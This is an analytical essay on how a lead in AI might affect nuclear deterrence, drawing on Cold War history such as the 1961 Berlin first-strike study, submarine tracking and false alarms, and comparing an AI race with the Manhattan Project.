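Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. AI could help schedule the work and find faults, but people and machines still have to weld the hull and test the reactor.

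Armed forces also have to learn to use what they buy. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the effect of AI depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. In his view, a force that cannot do this will be unable to benefit from the AI available to it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

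Slow institutions delay the victim as well as the attacker. In the timeline model, a two-year delay to both the threat and the countermeasure leaves the window unchanged. Delay helps the victim only if the attacker has to change more. That seems likely for a disarming strike, which needs new sensors, weapons and plans to work together, while the victim may need only to move its launchers differently. It is less likely when the threat is software and the countermeasure is a new submarine.

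Encryption is a current example. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could break widely used codes, and in 2016 the US standards agency announced a competition to find replacements. Because the warning came early, approved replacements already exist, although no quantum computer can yet break the old codes in practice. Many organisations have still not installed them.

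In December 2026, American security agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid switch to new encryption, as thezvi describes in *AI #197*. The Record, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), linked the agencies' warning to unpublished discoveries about codes now in use, though US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. The discoveries could leave large organisations less time for a switch they had expected to spread over years.

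### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

China is the best placed of America's rivals to keep up. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that China's AI industry could sustain a cycle in which uncertainty about an American attack gives China time to strengthen its deterrent, and the stronger deterrent gives it more time. China's factories would also help it keep up. To reach 1,500 warheads by 2035, China must add about 100 a year, so two years' warning would give it about 200 more even without speeding up production.

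China may also be quicker than the United States to put AI to military use. In late 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that China's AI companies had close ties to its armed forces, while a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement kept the best models out of much American defence work. If that difference lasts, any American lead in AI would be smaller in military use than in the laboratory.

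Russia starts with a better-protected arsenal than China but is less able to keep it protected. It has about seven times as many warheads, spread across silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers, so an attacker would need several of these to be vulnerable at the same time. But Russia has so little AI industry that, according to the essay, it could keep up only if another country supplied it with computers and advanced models. China has a reason to do so, since the United States would find it harder to plan against two capable rivals than one. If it did, Russia would depend on China for part of its deterrent.

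The smaller nuclear states have fewer warheads and often only one well-protected kind of force. A temporary ability to defeat submarines would expose almost all of Britain's deterrent. According to the essay, many of these states also rely on a stronger power. North Korea, for example, depends on China for coal and food.

The danger to these states also depends on who threatens them. Britain and France are American allies and can probably buy or share American AI. Pakistan plans mainly against India, which does not lead in AI either, so an American breakthrough would matter most to Pakistan if India got access to it. North Korea faces the United States directly and has the least room to hide its weapons. It would have to rely on tunnels, decoys and Chinese help, none of which requires advanced AI of its own.

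### Evidence that would favour each side

The pessimists' case would be stronger if AI began to speed up construction as much as research. A new sensor network or interceptor that went from design to mass deployment in a year or two would be strong evidence for their view, especially if it worked in realistic trials. It would also be strong evidence if a government turned out to have tracked a rival's launchers for years with software the rival didn't know about.

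The optimists' case would be stronger if AI research kept accelerating for several years while weapons programmes took as long as ever. It would also be stronger if a state with little AI, such as Russia or Pakistan, responded to a new threat within months by changing how its forces moved and hid.

A government could run a more direct test by using its best AI to search for its own submarines and launchers during exercises. If the searches kept failing, even with the latest models and full access to the sensor data, the government would probably have time to adapt its deterrent. If the searches suddenly began to succeed, the government would be warned, but rivals and the public would probably not learn the result.

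## What states did when they held or feared a nuclear advantage

Since 1945, no state has used a nuclear advantage to disarm a rival, and no state that feared for its own weapons has struck first. But only a handful of leaders have faced either situation, and none had advisers who could promise that a first strike would work.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some prominent people wanted it to attack the Soviet Union before that changed. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon has released, names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among them.

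The idea of striking first also reached President Truman. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1947 report on the nuclear tests at Bikini, which called for the country to revise its idea of aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider this, and bracketed the relevant paragraphs when they sent him the report. He never adopted the policy.

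The most outspoken calls for war came in 1950, when the American advantage was shrinking after the first Soviet test. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". *Winged Defiance* (2012), a doctoral dissertation, found that a circle of top Air Force generals held similar views, which went against the policy of both Truman and Eisenhower.

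*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the main reason for American restraint. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. But as Gentile points out, Truman wrote this after deterrence had become official doctrine, whereas the war plans of the 1940s were designed to win a war.

The practical obstacles were at least as large. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. By the middle of 1948 it had about 50 bombs, but only about 30 aircraft that could drop them. In 1949 a military study known as the Harmon Report estimated that a nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. The Soviet army could also overrun much of Western Europe, so Moscow could retaliate without nuclear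 weapons. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper from 1950, judged that American forces could deliver a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war.

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In 1946 a group of physicists estimated that another country would need about five years to build a bomb, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month.

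The US nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. However, the United States had only 50 bombs, so this period is a poor test of what a state could demand with an overwhelming advantage.

### Vulnerable bombers in the 1950s

By the mid-1950s the US arsenal had grown from hundreds of bombs to thousands. In September 1953 Eisenhower wondered, in a note to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. By the end of 1954 his government had formally rejected preventive war. That year Eisenhower told a group of officers that victory would leave a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok with no government, and asked what they would do with it. His objection would apply even to a perfect disarming strike, because it did not depend on retaliation.

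Rejecting preventive war did not rule out pre-emption. In 1954 the Air Force chief, General Nathan Twining, said his forces could "aim directly to disarm an enemy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and bomber command's first priority was the enemy's nuclear weapons. Robert Sprague, a government adviser, later recalled General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the bomber force, telling him in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, whatever national policy was. The story rests on Sprague's memory of a private conversation, but it suggests that much might have depended on one commander's reading of the intelligence.

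Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, from this period, warned that American weapons were vulnerable. He and his colleagues at RAND assumed that the United States knew too little about Soviet air bases to threaten them in return. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) shows that this assumption was wrong. American intelligence had interviewed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the war, including prisoners and German scientists, and had flown spy planes over Soviet bases. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about this work, called the Soviets "sitting ducks" and wrote in 1960 that their crews needed six to eight hours just to load their planes.

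The public debate was therefore about the vulnerability of the United States, which was much less vulnerable than the Soviet Union. Most strategists outside government did not know how large the American advantage was, which is a reason to be cautious about today's published estimates too.

The United States responded to its vulnerability by making its weapons harder to destroy. By 1960 about a third of its bombers could take off within 15 minutes, and the first submarines with Polaris missiles were at sea. It also kept some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board. This protected them from a surprise attack but led to several accidents, including crashes in Spain and Greenland that scattered plutonium.

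Later American scares had similar results. In 1966 McNamara ordered a study called STRAT-X because he was worried about more accurate Soviet missiles and Soviet missile defences. It surveyed 124 ways to base missiles, including on lorries, trains and barges. Only one of its final recommendations led to a new weapon, the Trident submarine missile (Mendenhall 2018, *Fluid Foundations*). The first submarine built for Trident went on patrol in 1982, 16 years after McNamara ordered the study.

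In the 1970s many American officials believed that new Soviet missiles could soon destroy most of America's silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, used Soviet documents to show that American analysts had greatly overestimated the missiles' accuracy. The officials' belief still helped cause the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

### The Berlin first-strike study, 1961

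In the summer of 1961 Khrushchev was threatening to end Western access to West Berlin. New American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had very few missiles able to reach the United States. It probably had four at operational launch sites. Long and Green write that Kennedy ordered a first-strike plan because of this intelligence.

Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, set out the idea in a memo that September. The existing war plan called for an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Kaysen proposed a much smaller surprise attack on bomber bases and missile sites, with a few dozen aircraft flying low to avoid radar. By later accounts, the study estimated that retaliation might kill two or three million Americans if the attack went well and 10 to 15 million if it went badly.

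Kennedy took the subject seriously enough to ask his commanders in writing whether they could achieve surprise. But General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told him that even if the United States struck first, some Soviet weapons would probably hit it. Shorter-range Soviet missiles could also have destroyed cities in Western Europe. The study horrified several of Kaysen's colleagues. In October Khrushchev dropped his deadline, so Kennedy never had to choose.

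This is the best-documented case of a government studying a disarming strike. The papers record what Kennedy's advisers told him, but not what he would have done if Soviet forces had closed the roads to Berlin and fighting had begun.

The United States announced its advantage instead of attacking. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States could hit back after a Soviet surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. A year later Khrushchev took a dangerous gamble, though one short of a first strike. He secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones.

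### Soviet threats to China, 1969

Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island on their border in March 1969. China had tested its first nuclear weapon less than five years earlier and had only a small, short-range force, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

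Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to end the Chinese threat with very large nuclear weapons, and that other officers opposed this. Shevchenko's account is second-hand, and most of the Soviet records that could test it remain closed. The approach in Washington may have been a bluff to make China negotiate. If Soviet leaders did consider an attack, they had reasons to hold back. A few Chinese nuclear weapons might have survived, China had an enormous army, and the Nixon administration had decided that a Chinese defeat would harm American interests.

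In October, China's leaders left Beijing, put the armed forces and their missile units on alert, and agreed to border talks. China faced roughly the situation people fear AI could create, in which a stronger rival might destroy its deterrent at any moment. It chose to disperse and negotiate, but it had almost nothing with which to disarm the Soviet Union, so striking first would have been suicidal.

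### Tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles

The United States came closest to a lasting nuclear advantage by tracking Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, these submarines had to sail between Greenland, Iceland and Britain into the Atlantic to bring American cities within range. The US Navy had laid lines of underwater microphones to listen for them. The microphones could detect distant submarines because, at a certain depth, changes in temperature and pressure bend sound back and forth so that it travels hundreds of miles with little loss. Once the microphones gave a rough position, an attack submarine followed the target, sometimes for its whole patrol. Trailing was so common that American submarines collided with the Soviet ones they were following at least three times in 1970.

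The US Navy planned to sink Soviet missile submarines as they fired their first missiles or, in some versions, when the trailing crew heard the missile hatches open, according to USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part III*. A former American intelligence official told Green and Long that in the 1970s the Navy could have destroyed every deployed Soviet missile submarine "on a signal". Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues discuss this testimony in their reviews of Green's book *The Revolution that Failed* (*Roundtable XXIII-11*, 2021). If the official was right, this part of the Soviet deterrent was highly vulnerable for years while most outside experts thought it was safe.

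Even so, this did not give the United States a disarming strike. In the same roundtable, the political scientist Charles Glaser notes that Soviet submarines were most vulnerable when Soviet silos were still hard to destroy. By the time American missiles could threaten the silos, the submarines had become safer. American analysts estimated in 1972 that better American land-based missiles might leave the Soviet Union with as few as 35 intercontinental missiles. Those could still have destroyed dozens of cities, and Glaser notes that Green does not say whether the estimate included missiles on submarines.

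The Soviet Union learned of the danger partly from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who began spying for it in the late 1960s. USS Nautilus describes how the Soviet navy rewrote its war plans after reading his material. From 1972 the navy also had submarines with missiles that could fly about 7,800 kilometres, so these submarines no longer had to cross the Atlantic. It kept many of them near home, protected by the rest of the fleet. Analysts at an American naval research centre inferred this strategy from Soviet writings, but CNA's *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the US Navy did not believe them until secret intelligence supported their conclusion.

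American naval strategy in the 1980s still explicitly targeted these submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war, as Ford and Rosenberg (2005) explain in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*. The American military also tried to track the mobile missiles that the Soviet Union introduced in 1985, and wanted to be able to destroy 50 to 75 per cent of them. Even meeting that goal would have left 25 to 50 of every 100 launchers, limiting the damage but not preventing it.

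Long and Green think American spies had some success against mobile missiles by intercepting their crews' radio messages. Skeptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that American intelligence had not studied the launchers beforehand, that the Iraqis avoided radio by using couriers and telephone lines, and that nuclear weapons do not require such precise locations. They doubt a nuclear state would accept communications as slow as Iraq's, but a state that wanted only to retaliate eventually might well do so.

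Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but noted that it often relies on words such as "likely" and "could have". Much of the record is still secret, especially on mobile missiles. The evidence on submarines is stronger because admirals and intelligence officials described their work in interviews, though pride in that work may have biased their accounts. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

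### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings.

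On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles, apparently because sunlight was reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alarm. He knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars did not confirm the warning.

In both cases officers doubted the alarm because they had a second source of information or a reason to expect something different. Neither alarm led to a leader having to decide whether to fire. The American case is well documented, while the Soviet one depends heavily on Petrov's own account, which became public in the 1990s. Petrov could not have launched anything, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars. Zatsepina warns that the known incidents are only a fraction of the possible close calls,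 because governments have kept others secret.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO headquarters staff practised the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had been running a programme called Operation RYaN since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. IDA, an American defence research institute, links the programme to Moscow's anxiety about the Reagan administration. During the exercise, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and crews reportedly loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft.

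Historians disagree about how close this came to war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. The board thought it was fortunate that Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, decided not to raise his own forces' alert in response. A 1984 CIA estimate had concluded that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack. More recently, the historian Simon Miles searched the records of the Soviet Union's allies and found little sign of panic.

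Under Operation RYaN, Soviet officers abroad had orders to report possible signs of a coming attack, such as lights burning late in ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said many of them sent in reports they did not believe, so an alarming report did not necessarily mean that the officer who sent it was alarmed. The available evidence suggests that Moscow did fear American intentions and took some unusual military precautions, but it does not show that any Soviet leader was about to order a strike. A strike would not have saved the Soviet Union, since it had no way to find the American submarines that could retaliate.

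### Whether secure retaliation makes superiority worthless

Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons fundamentally changed international politics. Once two states can both retaliate, extra weapons give neither a useful advantage, so they have little reason to compete. They should also be very cautious in a crisis. Supporters call this the theory of the nuclear revolution.

The superpowers were cautious but kept competing. Between 1969 and 1979 both built more capable weapons, and the United States put great effort into making its weapons more accurate and into hunting submarines. Defenders of the theory usually blamed military organisations and arms makers for pushing governments into pointless spending. Green tested this explanation against about 20,000 pages of American documents. He concluded that civilian leaders had chosen to compete because they thought the stalemate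 was fragile and that the United States could use its technology to exploit this.

Wohlstetter had written that a deterrent must overcome every obstacle to work, but Green argues that an attacker benefits even from partial success. If the attacker threatens only its rival's submarines, the rival must spend money protecting them and may feel less confident in a dispute, even though it could still retaliate.

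Glaser helped develop the theory that Green attacks. In Talmadge and colleagues' roundtable, he accepts that Soviet forces were less secure than he had thought and that the theory will probably need revising. But he finds few documents in which American leaders worked out how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack. They seem to have wanted better weapons without a clear idea of what they would achieve. Glaser also thinks Green underestimates the influence of the armed forces, whose support presidents needed to get arms control treaties through the Senate. Scott Sagan likewise wanted more weight given to organisations and bureaucracy, according to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*.

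Fiona Cunningham, another reviewer of the book, raised China as a counterexample, because for decades it kept a small arsenal and made little effort to match its rivals. Green admitted that his theory could not explain this. China's build-up since then fits his argument better, although it may only reflect China's fear that its deterrent is vulnerable.

Lieber and Press explain continued rivalry more simply, arguing that a state that is safe today still has reason to compete because a stalemate can end. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they agree that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could disarm the other. They think more accurate weapons, better sensors and smaller arsenals have since changed this, and they cite their 2006 model, in which an American first strike could have destroyed all of Russia's long-range weapons. Yet they accept that, with enough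 time and motivation, many countries could make their forces much safer.

Neither camp claims that anyone escaped the stalemate during the later Cold War. Green writes that it lasted throughout, and that American leaders often acknowledged it in private. His evidence is about peacetime competition and does not show that superiority wins crises or makes an attack more likely. Both camps could therefore expect a state with a modest AI lead to seek further advantage without attacking, though they would disagree about whether this was worthwhile.

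### Whether superiority wins crises

Historians disagree even about well-documented cases. In 1982 six former members of Kennedy's administration, including McNamara, wrote that nuclear superiority had not been crucial in the Cuban missile crisis. But according to Long and Green, the historians Marc Trachtenberg and Francis Gavin found that the administration believed it had a nuclear edge until shortly before Kennedy's death and based policy on that belief. The former officials' later beliefs may have affected how they remembered the crisis.

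Two statistical studies from 2013 tested whether a nuclear advantage helps a state get its way. Matthew Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force a state to do something. They found that neither having nuclear weapons nor having more of them made such threats more successful.

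The findings conflict less than they appear to. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, but Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at attempts to change another state's behaviour. Nuclear superiority could help a state keep what it has without helping it change what another state does.

Twenty crises is also a very small sample. If superiority made no difference and each crisis were independent, the stronger side would still win 14 or more of them about 6 per cent of the time. Kroenig's 52 observations add less information than 52 separate cases would, because he counted each pair of states from both sides. Strong states may also choose which crises to enter, and weak ones may give way before a crisis begins, so the data may leave out some cases in which superiority mattered most.

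Long and Green object that both studies measure the wrong thing, because the number of warheads is a poor guide to whether one side could find and destroy the other's. From the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States, but its submarines were easier to track. A lead in AI would make this problem worse, because it might give a state much better intelligence without adding any warheads, and researchers would have no public figure to count.

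### How far this history applies to AI

The absence of a nuclear attack since 1945 is reassuring only up to a point. Suppose that a leader with a real advantage would use it one time in four. The chance that four such leaders would all hold back is still

0.75^4 ≈ 0.32

so four cases of restraint cannot rule out a high risk. The longer record of peace between nuclear powers has a similar weakness. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be about 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year it would be about 10 per cent. Survivorship makes the record harder to interpret, because a world that had suffered such a war might have few historians left to study it.

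Some scholars think this overstates the role of luck. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that nuclear dangers have shrunk since the Cuban missile crisis and that warnings about them have been out of proportion. Leaders had good reasons for caution in most of these cases, and officers checked the alarms before acting. But the argument depends on close calls being visible, and many records are still closed. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) goes further and says that neither theory nor history has fully explained American leaders' main choices about nuclear weapons.

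The cases of fear are also of limited use as a guide. China in 1969 and the Soviet Union in 1983 could not have disarmed the rivals they feared, so they had little to gain from striking first. Nobody has seen how a government behaves when it both fears being disarmed and thinks it could disarm its opponent. Two states with similar AI capabilities might both be in that position.

Cold War states that feared an opponent's nuclear advantage also usually had years to adapt. The Soviet navy moved its submarines closer to home over about a decade, and Trident took longer. A state with only months might rely more on faster measures such as high alert, which made false alarms dangerous during the Cold War.

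The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is a weak guide to a decisive lead in AI, since Truman had too few bombs to win a war quickly. Kennedy had thousands, but his generals could not promise to stop every Soviet weapon. Even with a more effective first strike, a president might refuse to kill millions of people, or might not want to govern a ruined country. But uncertainty about retaliation was an important reason for restraint in nearly every case, and it is the reason a large lead in AI would be most likely to weaken.

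## Comparing the race for superintelligence with the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, gave the United States a four-year nuclear monopoly. Some people who expect superintelligence to be as decisive as the bomb think the government should build it in a similar way. The length of a lead in AI matters for deterrence because the leading state would need time to turn its AI into weapons. Pimpale thinks this would take two to five years. A four-year lead might therefore be enough, but a lead of a few months probably would not be, unless AI improved extremely fast.

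### Calls for a national project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028. The AI companies might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government, which would deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing and would not have to nationalise them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He argues that private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies, that competition would tempt them to neglect safety, and that no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Aschenbrenner has money at stake in AI's future, since he now runs a hedge fund that Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion.

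Five months after he published this, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the plan would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding. Two years later, private companies still build the leading American models, mostly with private money.

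### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to combine government data, supercomputers, AI agents and robotic laboratories into a platform for scientific research. The research covers fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but the order does not mention AGI.

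The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the $1 trillion the United States spends on research each year. That would be a large gain, but far smaller than the tenfold speedup in Pruet and colleagues' example. By its first anniversary the mission had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Gil and the laboratory directors declined to name a single achievement that would count as success.

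In October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to 12 of the projects, about $13 million each. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes one that aims to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes, and another that seeks better ways to extract rare-earth elements. The department now calls this work "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science, but it is funding research tools, not an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything.

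About 15 government agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. These commitments total less than 2 per cent of the investment in AI data centres, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts at over $400 billion. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and Gil says a lack of funding is limiting the mission. He has also denied reports that his office was diverting money from other research, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

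### The wartime project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or less than $50 billion in today's money. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. More than 80 per cent of the money went on the factories and reactors that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

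The government kept the project secret from most of Congress and even from Vice President Truman, but Soviet spies learned of it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and others passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

The Manhattan Project's scientists started work because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in November 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale. The project carried on, partly because Japan was still fighting. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because the German threat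 had gone.

The race with Germany shows that a government can badly misjudge how close its rival is, and that a large project may continue after its original purpose has disappeared. But China is a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models perform close to the best American ones. The committee thinks China gives its models away to make other countries dependent on them. This aim differs from winning a secret race to superintelligence, though a government could pursue both.

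### Companies and governments

In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' report, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while private companies design, make and distribute the chips for AI. Several participants in the roundtable the report describes thought that talk of a new Manhattan Project hides this difference, because the government cannot rely on secrecy or direct control over systems it does not build.

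The wartime project used companies too. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors for a profit of one dollar, but the government was its only customer for plutonium. Today's AI companies sell to more than a billion users, and a company with other customers can refuse the government's terms. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were openly disputing the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

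Selling AI to the public makes a long lead over rivals less likely. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A rival can extract capabilities by asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. The Manhattan Project did not face this risk because it had no customers. An AI company can slow the copying by keeping its best model for its own research, but it then loses revenue that would help pay for the next model.

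A government could still take control in an emergency. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, gives several precedents in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Lincoln took over the telegraph network during the Civil War, for example, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 might let a president compel AI companies to help in a war with China.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that a government takeover of AI development would probably be unnecessary. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but no government ran a secret project to develop it. Steel, computers and the internet were also vital in war, and governments mostly bought them from private suppliers. If thousands of industries similarly combine AI with their own tools, a government would have no single step to keep secret. The leading state might still have better weapons,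 but its advantage would come from many small leads that a rival could attack one at a time.

### Fissile material, chips and stolen models

Panda argues that the bomb never depended on one essential secret. Other countries were going to learn the physics, so efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have concentrated on enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make. Inspectors can estimate roughly how much of each a bomb needs, but nobody can estimate how much computing power a dangerous AI needs, because its capabilities also depend on data, training methods and design.

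AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar objection. A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the supply of advanced chips, but smugglers have moved many to China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. The essay concludes that chip controls can buy time but cannot stop the technology from spreading.

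The greatest difference may be how easily a spy can steal the finished product. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design in 1945, but it took until 1949 to produce enough plutonium and build the bomb. A thief who copied an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have the model itself. If the weights filled two terabytes, sending them over an ordinary 100-megabit connection would take less than two days:

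2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits / 10^8 bits per second = 160,000 seconds ≈ 44 hours

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Aschenbrenner thinks a spy might not need a model's weights, since someone could explain the most important algorithms in an hour-long phone call.

The thief would still need chips to run the model. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the US-China commission thinks China remains well behind in computing power, although Chinese companies have gained remote access to Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. If the United States had ten times as many equivalent chips as China, it could run ten copies of the stolen model for every Chinese one. It could still do more research than China, but no longer with a better model.

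If China stole the model's weights, it would have the same AI as its attacker and could use it to test decoys or look for flaws in its own command network. That could decide whether a disarming strike succeeds. The need for chips makes an American lead more likely to last than if only software mattered, but stolen weights could end the most dangerous part of that lead much sooner than spying ended the nuclear monopoly.

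### Recognising the breakthrough

The Manhattan Project had one physical goal, and a single test in July 1945 showed that the bomb worked. The destruction of Hiroshima three weeks later made that clear to everyone else. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test. Some officials still refused to believe the evidence, and Panda notes that Truman seems to have doubted it for years.

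Panda and Rehman both warn that superintelligence may arrive without a comparable signal. Aircraft cannot collect samples of it, and experts might disagree for months about whether a new model qualifies. This could prolong a lead, because rivals would respond later. But the leading state might not recognise its advantage either, or trust it enough to act on it.

AI Frontiers adds that a nuclear weapon has most of its value as soon as a state owns one, whereas the value of AI rises gradually as it improves. A 1945 bomb could still destroy a city today, but an AI from a few years ago would be of little use against a much better one. A state can therefore lose a lead in AI by improving more slowly than its rival.

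Gradual progress can still produce a large gap if it is fast enough. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead means tasks about three times as long:

10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

If AI research made progress five times faster, the same six months would mean tasks about 300 times as long:

10^2.5 ≈ 316

The example shows why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could matter so much, although task length doesn't measure military power. It also shows why a slower rival would fall further behind each month, unless it could steal or copy what the leader had learned.

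The military effect of superintelligence is harder to predict than that of the atomic bomb. By 1945 physicists knew roughly how powerful the bomb would be, and generals knew what destroying a city involved. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could find a submarine that today's sensors miss. Panda thinks AI may spread through armies and economies as electricity did, over a long period and with no equivalent of Hiroshima. Rivals would then have more time to copy it, so a lead would be less likely to become a decisive military advantage.

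### Scientists' warnings

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American project and later tried to stop the bomb from being used. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible. In 1945 he joined a group of Chicago scientists, led by James Franck, who warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They also correctly expected secrecy to protect the American lead for only a few years. The government rejected their advice, and the public could not read it until after the war.

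Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, warned about nuclear weapons after the war. Rehman compares them with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who now warn about its dangers. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, objects that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

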